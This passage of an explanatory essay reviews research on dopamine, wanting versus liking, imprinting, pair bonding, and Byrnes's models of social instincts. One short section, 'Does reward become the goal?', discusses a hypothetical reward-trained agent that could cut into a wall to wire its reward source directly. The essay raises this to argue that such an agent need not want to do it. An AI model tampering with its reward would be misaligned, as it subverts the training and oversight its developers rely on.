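Drugs that block dopamine receptors didn't weaken these reactions to sweetness, as they should have if dopamine produced pleasure. The researchers then used a toxin to destroy the dopamine connections. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they reacted to the sweet solution as normal rats do. When the researchers trained them to associate the taste with illness, they began to gape at it. These rats could still enjoy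 a taste and learn to dislike it, even though they no longer sought it out.

Adding dopamine also affects wanting and liking differently. In *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher "Wanting" But Not "Liking" for Sweet Rewards*, Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003) studied mice with only 10 per cent of the normal amount of the protein that clears away released dopamine, which left them with 70 per cent more dopamine at the junctions between neurons. These mice were more eager than normal mice to reach a sweet reward at the end of a runway, but they didn't show stronger signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar.

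The evidence from people is similar. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, but patients in studies cited by Robinson and Berridge gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about getting them. In other studies, suppressing dopamine reduced how much people wanted rewards but not how much they liked them.

According to Berridge, pleasure is a state that something triggers, and it has no object. A separate process attaches wanting to a particular cue or action, which the animal then desires. If he is right, an innate circuit that makes sugar pleasant doesn't by itself make anyone want sugar. The brain also has to attach wanting to a target, and that target may be learned.

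### Can a face measure pleasure?

A rat's facial reactions to a taste depend on what the taste is worth to the animal at the time, as a measure of pleasure should. Rats gape at a sweet taste after it has become linked to illness, and the salt-deprived rats showed signs of pleasure at very salty water. But rats can't report what they feel, and their faces might react without any feeling behind them.

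Researchers can also measure pleasure by watching how a rat licks. Rats lick in bursts, which get smaller when a sugar solution is weaker, so large bursts seem to mean that the drink tastes good. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that this measure leads to a different conclusion about dopamine. Drugs that block D2-like dopamine receptors shrink the bursts much as diluting the sugar does, which suggests that the drink has become less pleasant.

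The two methods may give different results because a rat at a drinking spout has to keep licking, while a rat with liquid already in its mouth doesn't have to do anything to get it. Smaller bursts of licking might then reflect weaker wanting. But if burst size partly measures wanting, it isn't a clean measure of pleasure, and facial reactions might have hidden flaws too. The experiments show convincingly that a rat's facial reactions to sugar don't need dopamine, but whether its pleasure does depends on how well those reactions measure pleasure.

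Researchers also disagree about what dopamine does for motivation. *Putting desire on a budget* describes experiments by Salamone and colleagues in which changing animals' dopamine affected which food they chose only when the preferred food took work to get. This suggests that dopamine makes animals more willing to exert effort, rather than making good food more attractive. The mutant mice had to run for their sweet reward, so their eagerness fits either explanation.

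### Rats that are drawn to the lever

In some rats, the cue for food becomes attractive in itself. In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) presented a lever for eight seconds and then delivered food to a tray in a different place, whether or not the rat had touched the lever.

The researchers had bred two lines of rats over 20 generations. Rats from one line were very active in unfamiliar places, and they learned to rush to the lever and touch it. Rats from the less active line went to the food tray when the lever appeared. Researchers call the first response sign-tracking (directed at the cue) and the second goal-tracking (directed at the food).

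Both lines learned at the same rate, so the lever was an equally good predictor of food for both, but the cue-directed rats wanted the lever more. Both lines poked their noses into a hole to make the lever appear, even though they got no food, but the lever reinforced this behavior more strongly in the cue-directed rats.

In five cue-directed rats, the trigger for dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens shifted from the food to the lever over six days of training, as expected if dopamine signals prediction error. In five food-directed rats, the food kept triggering dopamine release, even though the rats' behaviour showed that they expected the food. Ordinary laboratory rats showed the same two patterns.

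Flagel and colleagues also trained rats for seven sessions while a drug blocked their dopamine receptors, and tested them without the drug in the eighth. The cue-directed line hadn't learned to approach the lever. The food-directed line had learned to go to the tray just as well as rats that had never received the drug. The researchers concluded that dopamine makes a cue attractive and isn't a universal teaching signal.

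The review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* takes a similar view. It cites experiments in which silencing dopamine neurons during the cue prevented cue-directed learning but spared food-directed learning. But *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* found that food-directed learning also needs dopamine, acting through D1 receptors, while learning to approach a lever needs both D1 and D2 receptors. In that study, the cue for going to the tray was a clicking sound rather than a lever, so the two tasks differed in cue as well as response. Dopamine probably matters more for making cues attractive than for learning what they predict, but the division is less clear than the 2011 experiment suggested.

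People can be drawn to cues in a similar way. Robinson and Berridge mention drug users who "chase ghosts" by looking for pebbles that resemble lumps of the drug. A pebble can't give pleasure and contains no drug to raise dopamine, and the user may know this, but its resemblance to the drug is enough to make it attractive.

### What happens when the food goes bad

An *outcome-devaluation* experiment tests whether an animal acts because it expects a particular result. A rat first learns that pressing a lever produces a certain food. Then, away from the lever, that food makes it ill. Finally, the lever returns but no longer produces food. If the rat had been pressing because it expected that food, it should now press less. If it had been pressing only because pressing was rewarded in the past, it should carry on, since pressing was never followed by illness.

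*Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Millard, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) reports a version of this test with a sound that predicted food. The rats ate the food in an unfamiliar place. The researchers injected half of them with lithium chloride immediately afterwards, which made them ill. They injected the others six hours later, when the rats were unlikely to link the illness to the food. After three days of this, the researchers played the sound again, and the first group spent less time at the food port. These rats had never heard the sound while ill, so it must have brought the food to mind.

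Behaviour can also persist after the outcome has lost its value, and many researchers call such behaviour a habit. Robinson and Berridge retell a story by the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking, only for the visitor to point out that he was smoking. Guthrie was so used to lighting a cigarette after eating that he had done it without noticing. Past rewards had shaped this behaviour, but he didn't have a cigarette in mind as a goal, and he was trying not to smoke.

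But persistence alone doesn't prove that a behaviour is a habit. Edward Tolman, who originated this kind of test, thought that too much training distorted what a rat expected. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the rat may want the cue very strongly. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* supports their suggestion. It reports that rats kept approaching a lever after its food had lost value, but approached the tray less. Derman and colleagues disputed this difference in a later study, according to *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model*.

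### Pressing a lever for dopamine

In the 1950s, James Olds let rats press a lever that sent current through an electrode in their brains, with no external reward. They pressed it for as long as 24 hours without stopping to eat or rest, until they collapsed. The psychiatrist Robert Heath later gave a patient a button that stimulated the patient's own brain. The patient pressed it repeatedly and protested when the researchers disconnected it. Heath thought the stimulation was pleasurable, but someone who wanted it without enjoying it might also keep pressing.

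An electrode activates many kinds of cell at once, so these results don't show which signal the rats and the patient were pursuing. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* argues that dopamine neurons aren't a necessary link in making brain stimulation rewarding.

Researchers can stimulate only dopamine neurons by making them sensitive to light and shining light through an optical fibre. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice quickly learned to press the lever that delivered this stimulation and showed no sign of becoming sated. In *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, rats worked much more vigorously for the stimulation when a sensory cue came with it. Dopamine may have made the cue attractive, in which case these rats were partly working for the cue.

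But the dopamine might simply strengthen whatever the animal has just done, so the animal could press a lever for stimulation without having the stimulation in mind. Millard and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities.

The rats learned that one sound came with sugar pellets and another with one second of light pulses that stimulated their dopamine neurons. They then learned to press one lever for pellets and another for stimulation. In the test, the researchers played the sounds while both levers were available but produced nothing. If a sound brought one particular reward to mind, the rat should press the lever for that reward. If the sound had only gained a general value, the rat should press both levers more.

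Six rats received 20 pulses a second, which is close to how fast dopamine neurons fire when something is better than expected. They pressed for the stimulation at first, but lost interest when it took an average of five or ten presses to get it. They would still work that hard for pellets. In the test, the sound paired with stimulation didn't clearly increase their pressing on either lever.

Five other rats received 50 pulses a second, which is much faster than these neurons normally fire. They worked about as hard for the stimulation as for pellets. The sound paired with stimulation made them press the stimulation lever in particular, just as the sound paired with pellets made them press the pellet lever. They seem to have expected the stimulation as they would a particular food. Recordings from other rats showed that both rates made the neurons fire about the same number of times, but the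 faster rate packed the firing into a shorter time and released more dopamine.

The slower stimulation could still produce learning. In a second experiment, nine rats learned that a light predicted food, and the researchers then added a sound to the light. Blocking should have kept the rats from learning much about the sound, since the light already predicted the food. But the rats did learn about it when the researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons at 20 pulses a second as the food arrived. The devaluation test used this same sound, so the dopamine had led the rats to expect a particular food.

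These results suggest that a normal burst of dopamine can teach an animal to expect something without the animal working to get the burst itself. But the groups were small, and the slower stimulation had some appeal, since rats would poke their noses into a hole many times for it if each poke worked. It also released less dopamine than a food pellet did, so the rats may have refused to press ten times for it only because it was a weak reward. The rats that worked for the faster stimulation may have wanted a strange sensation rather than a training signal.

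### Drugs that people want without enjoying

Most addictive drugs increase dopamine activity, so they might have a similar effect to the faster stimulation. Millard and colleagues suggest that people with an addiction seek a specific sensory experience, and that cues and actions linked to the drug haven't become valuable in themselves.

Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes a vulnerable person's dopamine system react more strongly, especially to reminders of the drug, and that this can last for years. The person comes to want the drug more and more, even if they enjoy it no more than before, or less. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal is over. Habit alone couldn't explain addiction, because someone who needs drugs every day has to find money, locate a seller and negotiate a price, which often means solving new problems.

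The behavior of cocaine users in Marian Fischman's research is difficult to explain as a search for an experience. The users could press one button for cocaine or another for salt water, both delivered into a vein. One day, the cocaine dose was too small to produce any pleasure or measurable effect on the heart and circulation. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine they believed was a placebo but wouldn't work for a real placebo.

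Robinson and Berridge interpret this as wanting without pleasure or a conscious desire for the drug. A simpler possibility is that the drug strengthened the presses that came before it, as it might have strengthened any other movement. In either case, the users weren't pursuing an outcome they could name.

Some researchers doubt that the incentive-sensitization theory applies to opioids, because they think opioids can be addictive without the dopamine system that the theory depends on. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that it does apply, but acknowledge that this is controversial.

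### Does reward become the goal?

Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. Suppose a child tastes a strawberry for the first time and the taste is rewarding. The reward strengthens whatever led up to it, such as noticing something red and reaching for it. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward, because the child had none. After this happens enough times, the child wants strawberries. To want reward as such, the child would need a concept of reward, and that concept would have to gain value too. Turner therefore thinks it is a mistake to assume that anything trained by reward will try to maximize reward.

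Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion from his account of value. When a plan comes to mind, the brain judges it by the current value of the concepts in it, which may differ greatly from the reward the plan would bring. Byrnes has never taken cocaine and is sure it would give him very intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him mostly indifferent because he has never had those feelings while thinking about cocaine. Trying it would change its value, and he might then want it again, but the values he has beforehand determine whether he tries it.

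Byrnes thinks most people do want to feel good, because feeling good is also a concept that can gain value. But they also value other things. He considers a mathematician who wants to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. He guesses that the wish comes from innate drives to satisfy curiosity and to be admired, and he imagines how the mathematician would respond to various offers:

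| Offer | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| A pill that creates a false memory of having found the proof | Refuses |
| A pill that feels as good as discovery and admiration but involves neither | Refuses, as with cocaine |
| A pill that promises the experience of an important discovery and of admiration, but not this proof | Accepts, expecting to solve some other problem |
| Someone else's proof, with permission to take all the credit | Some people would accept |

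If the mathematician wanted only the feeling, the second pill should be as attractive as the third. Byrnes expects the mathematician to refuse because they judge the pill before taking it, and it contains nothing they value yet.

These are guesses about an imaginary person, and surveys about a similar choice complicate them. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, which seems to show that they value real achievements and real friends over the experience of having them. Felipe De Brigard instead asked people whether they would want to leave if they learned that their whole life so far had taken place in such a machine. Many said they would stay, and their answers depended on what he told them about their life outside.

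De Brigard suggested that people prefer the life they already have. If so, refusing to plug in is weak evidence that people value reality. Byrnes's account can explain both answers, because the people and projects in a familiar life are the ones that have gained value, even if a machine produced them. But because his account fits both answers, the surveys are a weak test of it. Surveys also record only what people say they would do, and people may be wrong about their own behavior, as Fischman's cocaine users were about which button they had just been pressing.

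One objection to Turner and Byrnes is that a clever enough agent would work out where its reward comes from. Suppose a button delivers reward through a wire behind the wall. An agent that values the button might realise that it could get the same reward by cutting into the wall and connecting the wire directly. Byrnes replies that the agent could know this without wanting to do it. As the agent sees it now, tampering with the wire would destroy what it cares about and stop it from caring. If it did try the wire, though, its values would change and it would want to do it again.

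The experiments with light mostly fit this account. At normal firing rates, dopamine taught rats about food, but they wouldn't work hard for the dopamine itself. At unnaturally fast rates, rats that had experienced the stimulation came to pursue it. Outcome devaluation also supports the idea that animals pursue particular things, since a rat's behavior can depend on how much it now values one food. Cue-directed rats fit Turner's claim that reward can make almost anything attractive if it comes at the right time, even a useless lever. They fit Byrnes's picture of judging plans less well, because a rat that has a plan for getting food has no reason to touch the lever. Habits like Guthrie's are another exception, because he smoked without planning to.

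### Differences between individuals

The two lines of rats show that individuals can learn the same fact and come to want different things. Breeding produced that difference, so genes must contribute to it. Robinson and Berridge report that in people, a tendency to be drawn to cues is associated with impulsive behaviour.

People also differ in how readily they become addicted. According to Robinson and Berridge, 25 to 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted, while fewer than 4 per cent of those who take prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. These figures compare different people in different circumstances, so they don't isolate an inborn vulnerability. In animals, how strongly drugs sensitise the dopamine system depends on genes, sex, hormones, past stress and the setting in which the animal receives the drug.

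Individuals may also differ in their appetite for dopamine stimulation itself. Among the nine rats in the blocking experiment, those that learned more from the slower stimulation also tended to press more for the faster stimulation, with a correlation of about 0.6. Millard and colleagues take this as a sign that both effects come from the same neurons. But the light may have reached more dopamine neurons in some rats than in others, which would have strengthened both effects even if the rats did not differ in what they were inclined to want.

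## How attachment to a parent, mate or offspring is learned

Young geese have an innate drive to stay close to their mother, but their genes can't specify which goose she is. They learn what she looks like soon after hatching, through *filial imprinting*. If she isn't there, a gosling may imprint on another animal, or even on a boot or a box, and follow that instead.

Some mammals also imprint, and they can do so through other senses. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, describes newborn spiny mice that were exposed to the smell of cinnamon or cumin and then preferred that smell for up to ten days.

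### Byrnes's sketch

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes works out how a brain with a steering subsystem and learned predictors could produce imprinting. He offers this as an exercise and says he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it is correct. The sketch has four steps:

1. An innate detector in the optic tectum, the bird's version of the superior colliculus, responds to anything that looks roughly like a mother. It can't be very discerning, since boots and boxes set it off.
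2. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, the detector's response serves as the correct answer for a learned predictor devoted to "mother". The predictor strengthens its connections from whatever the gosling is looking at.
3. After that period the predictor's error signal is always zero, so its connections never change again.
4. The predictor's output travels along a genetically specified connection to the steering subsystem. An innate rule there rewards the gosling for being near the matching object, for looking at it and for planning to get closer.

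A crude detector is good enough because the first mother-like thing a gosling sees is almost always its mother. But the learning has to stop, unlike in the spider predictor, which comes to match its detector more closely with every encounter. If the "mother" predictor kept learning, the detector would train it to respond to every passing goose, and the gosling would become attached to geese in general.

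### Two systems in the chick

Most of the experimental evidence comes from domestic chicks. In a typical experiment, a chick spends some time in front of a rotating red box or blue cylinder lit from inside. Later it chooses between the two. Its preference score is the percentage of its approach activity directed at the familiar object, so 50 means no preference and 100 means it approached only that object.

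Fifteen minutes of training with a recording of a hen's call playing gave chicks a preference for the training object that lasted at least two days. An hour of training produced about the same preference score but made the preference more resistant to change when the researchers showed the chicks the other object the next day.

Gabriel Horn and his colleagues traced the memory to a small part of the chick's forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM). Chicks that lost the IMM on both sides before training didn't imprint, and the researchers found no other effects on their behaviour. In normal chicks, more places in the IMM responded to the training object after imprinting than before.

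Horn and McCabe then noticed that the effect of this damage depended on the object. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) reports that damage to the IMM eliminated chicks' preferences for coloured boxes and cylinders but only partly reduced their preferences for a stuffed jungle fowl, so something about the fowl attracted chicks even without the IMM.

Mark Johnson and Horn took the stuffed fowl apart and rearranged the pieces, and found that the attraction depended on the head and neck. Later work narrowed this down to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth. The attraction isn't specific to chickens, since chicks that have never seen an animal will also approach a stuffed duck or polecat, a predator. It doesn't appear in chicks left undisturbed in a dark incubator, but a little handling is enough to bring it out. Chicks are also attracted to things that move like living animals.

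These findings led to a *two-process theory*, in which an innate preference draws the chick towards animals and a separate system learns the features of whichever animal the chick stays near. Morton and Johnson extended the theory to newborn babies.

### How well the sketch fits

Like the two-process theory, Byrnes's sketch has a crude innate detector and a learned recogniser, but in his sketch the detector supplies the correct answers that the recogniser learns from. In the two-process theory, the innate preference only influences what the chick approaches and looks at, and the learning system learns from exposure alone.

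Chicks will imprint on a red box, which fits the two-process theory easily because the box has no face. Byrnes can explain this too if his detector responds to boxes, but another experiment is harder for him to explain. Researchers sent electrical pulses into the IMM for five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 pulses per second. When the chicks later saw flashing lights, they approached the one that flashed at the rate of their own stimulation. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain had no such effect. The chicks had apparently acquired a preference without a detector responding to anything mother-like, though the pulses may have bypassed a step that normally needs one.

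The evidence doesn't support the optic tectum as the location of the detector either. McCabe describes a comparison of chicks that preferred an intact model fowl with chicks that preferred a scrambled one. A marker of neural activity in the tectum showed no significant difference between the two groups. However, the preoptic area, where Byrnes expects to find a signal for members of the same species, responded more to a live chick than to a rotating model of one.

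Byrnes's reward rule also doesn't explain one stage of imprinting. If a chick gets reward for being near a match, it should always prefer the familiar object. But in one experiment, chicks that had seen a red or yellow object for 15 minutes pressed a pedal to see the other colour. After an hour of exposure, they chose the familiar one. Patrick Bateson proposed that a liking for slight novelty grows alongside the liking for the familiar and is briefly stronger. This could lead a chick to look at its mother from new angles and learn that the different views are all of the same bird.

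The learning system stores more than a picture. Ducklings that had imprinted on a pair of objects with the same shape later preferred other matching pairs of unfamiliar objects, while those that had imprinted on a mismatched pair preferred new mismatched pairs. Results were similar for colour. A drive to follow can therefore attach to an abstract relation, which supports Byrnes's more general claim that innate drives can come to target learned concepts.

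### What opens and closes the sensitive period

A *sensitive period* is a stage of life when a particular kind of experience has an unusually strong effect. The sensitive period for imprinting usually lasts several days, longer than the three hours in Byrnes's sketch.

The thyroid hormone T3 helps to open the sensitive period for imprinting. Its level in a chick's brain peaks around hatching and rises again when the chick imprints. Blocking the enzyme that produces T3 prevents imprinting, while injecting T3 extends the sensitive period by several days. But the injections don't work beyond about ten days after hatching, so the hormone can't be the only control.

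Imprinting itself helps to end the sensitive period. Once a chick has a familiar object to follow, it avoids unfamiliar ones and so has little opportunity to learn about them. Chicks can still imprint on a second object if they see it for long enough. In one experiment, chicks preferred whichever ball they had seen first, green or blue, and switched after prolonged exposure to the other.

In a later experiment, chicks that had switched their preference to a second object returned to their first preference after three days alone. Johan Bolhuis and Bateson varied which object came first and found that chicks tended to return to the first object either way. This suggests that the chicks had not simply forgotten both objects and fallen back on an innate preference for one of them. Chicks can also imprint on a third object after the second.

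These results contradict the third step of Byrnes's sketch, at least for chicks. The first attachment has a lasting advantage, but the learning system doesn't shut down. Two computer models show how the first attachment could gain this advantage without a timer. In a network by Bateson and Horn, one of several recognition units comes to respond to the first object and then suppresses the others. Connections in use strengthen four times as fast as competing ones weaken. An experiment in which chicks were trained on one object and then another put this ratio at 4.3, although the estimate relied on many of the model's assumptions. In the other network, by O'Reilly and Johnson, learning also ends the sensitive period, and some memory of the first object survives training on a second.

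A new attachment also takes time to become stable. Researchers trained chicks for two hours in total and let one group rest in the dark from the fifth to the eleventh hour after training began. Another group stood in a wheel that turned for a minute at a random time in every half-hour, which prevented long sleep. The rested chicks later had an average preference score of 84.8, while the disturbed chicks scored 56.2 and showed no sign of having imprinted. The same disturbance during the next six hours did not have this effect on the rested chicks.

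### Sheep that prefer goats

Early experience can also determine which animals an adult wants to mate with. Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues tested this in mammals by swapping newborn sheep and goats (*Mothers determine sexual preferences*, 1998). Goats raised 21 lambs and sheep raised 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*.

The young animals lived in mixed groups, so they also met their own species. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that they played and groomed like their foster species, but fostering didn't change their aggression, climbing, feeding or calls. As adults, the males strongly preferred to socialise and mate with females of the foster mother's species. The females had a similar but weaker preference.

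The researchers then moved the animals into flocks of their own species for three years. The males' preferences hardly changed. Within one or two years, the females wanted to mate only with their own species, though they kept some social interest in females of the other species. Castrating males within two days of birth only slightly weakened their altered social preference. Castrated males that later received testosterone had the same mating preference as intact males.

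Kendrick and colleagues attribute the males' preferences to their bond with the mother, and found that faces were important in determining whom the animals were attracted to. An older experiment supports the idea that the mother matters, though not conclusively. Price and Tomlinson (1979), in *Species affinities in domestic sheep and goats*, took 27 male lambs and 27 male kids from their mothers before they had suckled and fed them from artificial teats. They raised 15 of the lambs each with a kid, and the remaining animals in same-species pairs.

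At about eight months, each animal could choose to stand near a group of male sheep or a group of male goats. Lambs raised with kids behaved like goats, and kids raised with lambs behaved like sheep. After 34 to 90 days with their own species, these preferences had reversed. The reversal was more complete in goats that had spent at least 57 days with other goats.

The males in this experiment may have been more flexible because they had no foster mother. But Price and Tomlinson measured only whose company the males sought, and a preference for companions might be easier to change than a preference for mates. The goats in the test were also livelier and more attractive to both species, which makes the preferences harder to interpret.

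How much the target of an innate drive depends on early learning can differ between the sexes and even between closely related species. Harvard Magazine's *Of Mice and Mating* (2018) describes a swap of young between cotton mice and white-footed mice. Cotton mice raised by white-footed mice later mated with white-footed mice. Among white-footed mice, only males seemed to imprint on their foster parents.

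The sexual drive isn't always strongest towards the closest match, either. Male Japanese quail prefer females that look slightly different from their nestmates, and quail of both sexes prefer first cousins over the birds they grew up with. Chickens also prefer slightly unfamiliar birds, but not if they lost the IMM soon after hatching. The memory that leads a chick to follow a close match therefore also seems to help it avoid mating with close relatives as an adult.

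An attachment that forms early and then resists change keeps a young animal from following whichever adult happens to be nearby, but it also makes mistakes hard to undo. The goat-raised rams didn't correct theirs even after three years among sheep. Such mistakes should be rare in nature, where the animal that feeds a lamb is nearly always a sheep. A chick's attachment is less rigid, because a chick that loses its mother can attach itself to another hen and still return to its mother if she reappears.

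### Pair bonds and parental bonds

Adults can form new attachments too. Prairie voles are small rodents that form lasting bonds with a mate, and the learning starts with an event rather than at a fixed age. Females can form a bond after six hours with a male, and mating speeds up the process. To measure a bond, researchers let a vole choose between its partner and a stranger of the opposite sex, and record how long it huddles with each.

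Oxytocin, a hormone that also acts in the brain, was for years the main candidate for the innate signal behind this learning. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes experiments in which oxytocin infused into the brain made female prairie voles prefer their partner to a stranger. A drug that blocks oxytocin receptors prevented this. Prairie voles also have many more oxytocin binding sites in the nucleus accumbens than closely related voles that don't form pair bonds.

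Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues used gene editing to produce three lines of voles without working oxytocin receptors. They report in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023) that males and females from these lines still preferred their partners to strangers. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* explains that the voles had lived with their partners for a week before the test. That might have been long enough to hide a delay in bonding.

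Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) note in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* that voles without the receptor seem to take longer to develop a preference for a partner and are friendlier to strangers. They recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens of 17 females and 20 males, about half of them without the receptor. At the first meeting, females without it spent less time than normal females investigating the male and sitting beside him. Males without it investigated the female more than normal males did and never attacked her.

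When the females met their partners again on the fourth day, much of this difference had disappeared. Females with and without the receptor both spent more time beside the partner than at the first meeting, and in both groups sniffing him (other than around the genitals) produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens. So the receptor influences how quickly a bond forms and how voles treat strangers, but a vole that lacks it can still learn to prefer one individual.

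The drug experiments can still be right, because a vole that has never had the receptor may develop other ways of bonding, while a drug blocks the receptor in an adult brain that developed with it. Vasopressin, a related hormone, may provide one alternative, since blocking one of its receptors before mating can prevent males from forming a preference for their mate. If several signals can train the attachment, removing one should slow the learning but not prevent it.

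Parents also become attached to particular young. Sheep and goat mothers normally bond only with their own offspring, so their drive to care for young evidently has a learned target too. Kendrick's experiment therefore worked only because the mothers accepted newborns of another species. Oxytocin receptors aren't essential for parental care in voles, but females with extra receptors in the nucleus accumbens gave more care to unfamiliar pups.

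### Fear of strangers

Many small children are happy to see an adult they know and frightened of one they don't, especially if the stranger picks them up. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches a possible mechanism for this as another exercise, without claiming to know that it works this way in people. He supposes that an innate detector responds to the sight, sound and smell of any adult, and that the default reaction is fear. The steering subsystem calms the child if learned predictors predict safety or affection.

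| Stage | Innate detector | What the child has learned to expect | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting | Adult present | Nothing in particular | Fear |
| Start of the second meeting | Adult present | Fear | Fear |
| After the stranger has stayed and played | Adult present | Fear, but a new toy suggests that it is time to play | Relaxation |
| Third meeting | Adult present | Safety and play | Relaxation |

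The fear ends only when something other than the fear itself corrects it, as with the mice that learned to ignore a looming shadow. Byrnes suggests that brainstem circuits register that time has passed without harm, while other predictors respond to the toy.

Chicks partly fit Byrnes's sketch. A chick that has imprinted avoids an unfamiliar object at first, but can become attached to it after long exposure. However, a newly hatched chick will approach almost anything conspicuous and becomes wary only when it has something familiar to prefer, whereas in Byrnes's sketch fear is the default from the start. Researchers could test which pattern humans follow by checking whether babies fear strangers before they have become attached to anyone.

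Unlike the "mother" predictor in Byrnes's imprinting sketch, the one that learns about strangers never stops learning. A child can therefore become comfortable with a new babysitter, and afraid again if the babysitter turns out to be unkind. But the child can judge only by what has happened so far, so an adult who acts friendly to gain the child's trust will seem as safe as one who means well.

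## Where compassion and the desire for approval might come from

No sense organ detects that a friend is pleased with you. You might learn this from a smile, a letter or a rumour, any of which could also mean something else. Byrnes imagines Jun telling him that Xiu thinks he is cute, and then that Fang does. The two sentences sound nearly alike, yet he would react to them very differently. A learned predictor could link either sentence to a reaction, but only if an innate circuit had supplied correct answers on earlier occasions, and innate circuits can't interpret what such sentences mean.

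Byrnes thinks the brain trains its predictors on its own feelings, the only ones it can check directly. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (first posted in 2024, revised in May 2026), he proposes that these predictors learn to recognise a person's own feelings and then respond, for a fraction of a second at a time, to what somebody else seems to feel.

### Why other people's pain keeps hurting

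*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives the simplest version of the idea. One predictor, which predicts cringing, has learned to respond to the thought "my stomach is getting punched". The thought "his stomach is getting punched" shares some of the same concepts, so it produces a weaker cringe signal. Byrnes calls such a signal a *transient empathetic simulation*. It is brief and involuntary, like thinking of a chair when you see one.

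If the predictor kept learning, this signal would soon disappear. Suppose your own injuries have given the concepts "pain" and "me" a weight of 0.5 each, while "Rita" has a weight of 0. When you see Rita burn her hand, "pain" and "Rita" are active, so the prediction is 0.5. But your own hand is fine, so the actual signal is 0. With a learning rate of 0.25, the rule from the spider example lowers the weights of "pain" and "Rita" by 0.125 each. The next time Rita hurts herself, the prediction is only 0.25, and the time after that it is 0.125. Your own injuries would slow the decline, but eventually the predictor would learn to tell her pain from yours, and seeing her hurt would have no effect on you.

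So if the brain learns this way, compassion can't simply be a side effect of similar thoughts producing similar reactions. Something has to stop the predictor from learning when it responds to someone else.

### From Rita's burn to your reaction

Suppose you are in the office kitchen, feeling fine, when Rita burns her hand on the kettle. Innate detectors respond to her face, voice and movements, and they all trigger what Byrnes calls the *social attention reflex*. He called it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag until April 2026, when he renamed it because he now thinks of it as fast and involuntary, like the startle reflex. A learned predictor can also trigger it, so it can occur when you merely think about Rita.

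The reflex draws your attention to Rita and, for a moment, away from your own body. The parts of the cortex that represent bodily feelings have to match the signals from your body when you attend to it, but when your attention is elsewhere, they can represent whatever fits the rest of your thoughts. Right now you are thinking about Rita wincing and clutching her hand. You learned from your own injuries that pain goes with wincing. That association also works in reverse, so seeing her wince activates the concept of pain.

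A predictor that Byrnes calls an *interoceptive concept finder* responds to this concept. It learns only while you are attending to your own body, when the concept of pain occurs together with real displeasure. At other times it still produces output, but its learning rate is zero. It therefore signals displeasure when Rita burns herself, and the lack of pain in your own hand doesn't train it to stop. A gate in the steering subsystem lets this signal through only while the social attention reflex is active, so any signal that gets through is about another person.

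The brain also needs a separate predictor for how Rita affects you. If she were a tyrannical boss, that predictor would learn to make you tense whenever she approached, even when she was in a good mood.

What happens next depends on a quantity in the steering subsystem that Byrnes calls the "friend (+) vs enemy (–)" parameter. If you regard Rita as a friend, her displeasure is unpleasant for you and her pleasure is rewarding. If you regard her as an enemy, the effects reverse. The size of the effect depends on arousal, which jumps for a fraction of a second when you recognise someone and tracks how much seems to be at stake. You may like your neighbour and your boss equally but react more strongly to your boss's moods.

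Byrnes gives no numbers, but the simplest version of his proposal multiplies how the other person seems to feel by the friend-or-enemy setting and by arousal.

| Rita's relation to you | How she seems to feel | Friend or enemy | Arousal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | −0.8 | +1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Friend and boss | −0.8 | +1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Enemy | −0.8 | −1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |

If Rita is a friend, running cold water over her hand becomes attractive because you expect it to end something unpleasant. If she is an enemy, you may enjoy the scene and not help her. Byrnes suspects that the friend-or-enemy setting is really two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do. Crossing zero might then change the kind of reaction as well as its sign, because a strongly negative setting leads to physical attack.

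This differs from ordinary empathy, which may take effort and last much longer. Byrnes thinks ordinary empathy occurs when the predictor's signal is strong and persistent enough for the steering subsystem to begin acting on it, so you come to share the other person's feeling. A brief signal can just as well lead to cruelty.

The arrangement works only for feelings. If you imagine that Rita is looking at a saxophone, the steering subsystem can't use that information, because it has signals for pain, arousal and pleasure but none for a saxophone. Byrnes concludes that social drives can't respond directly to what other people see or think. Rita's opinion of you can affect this circuit only through how she feels when she thinks about you.

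### How the same circuit could make people want approval

Byrnes argues that the circuit behind compassion can also produce a desire for approval, with no extra machinery, because it is most active when people are paying attention to you. Extra machinery might seem necessary because the brain must tell whether Rita's feelings are about you, as they are when she approves of you but not when she burns herself.

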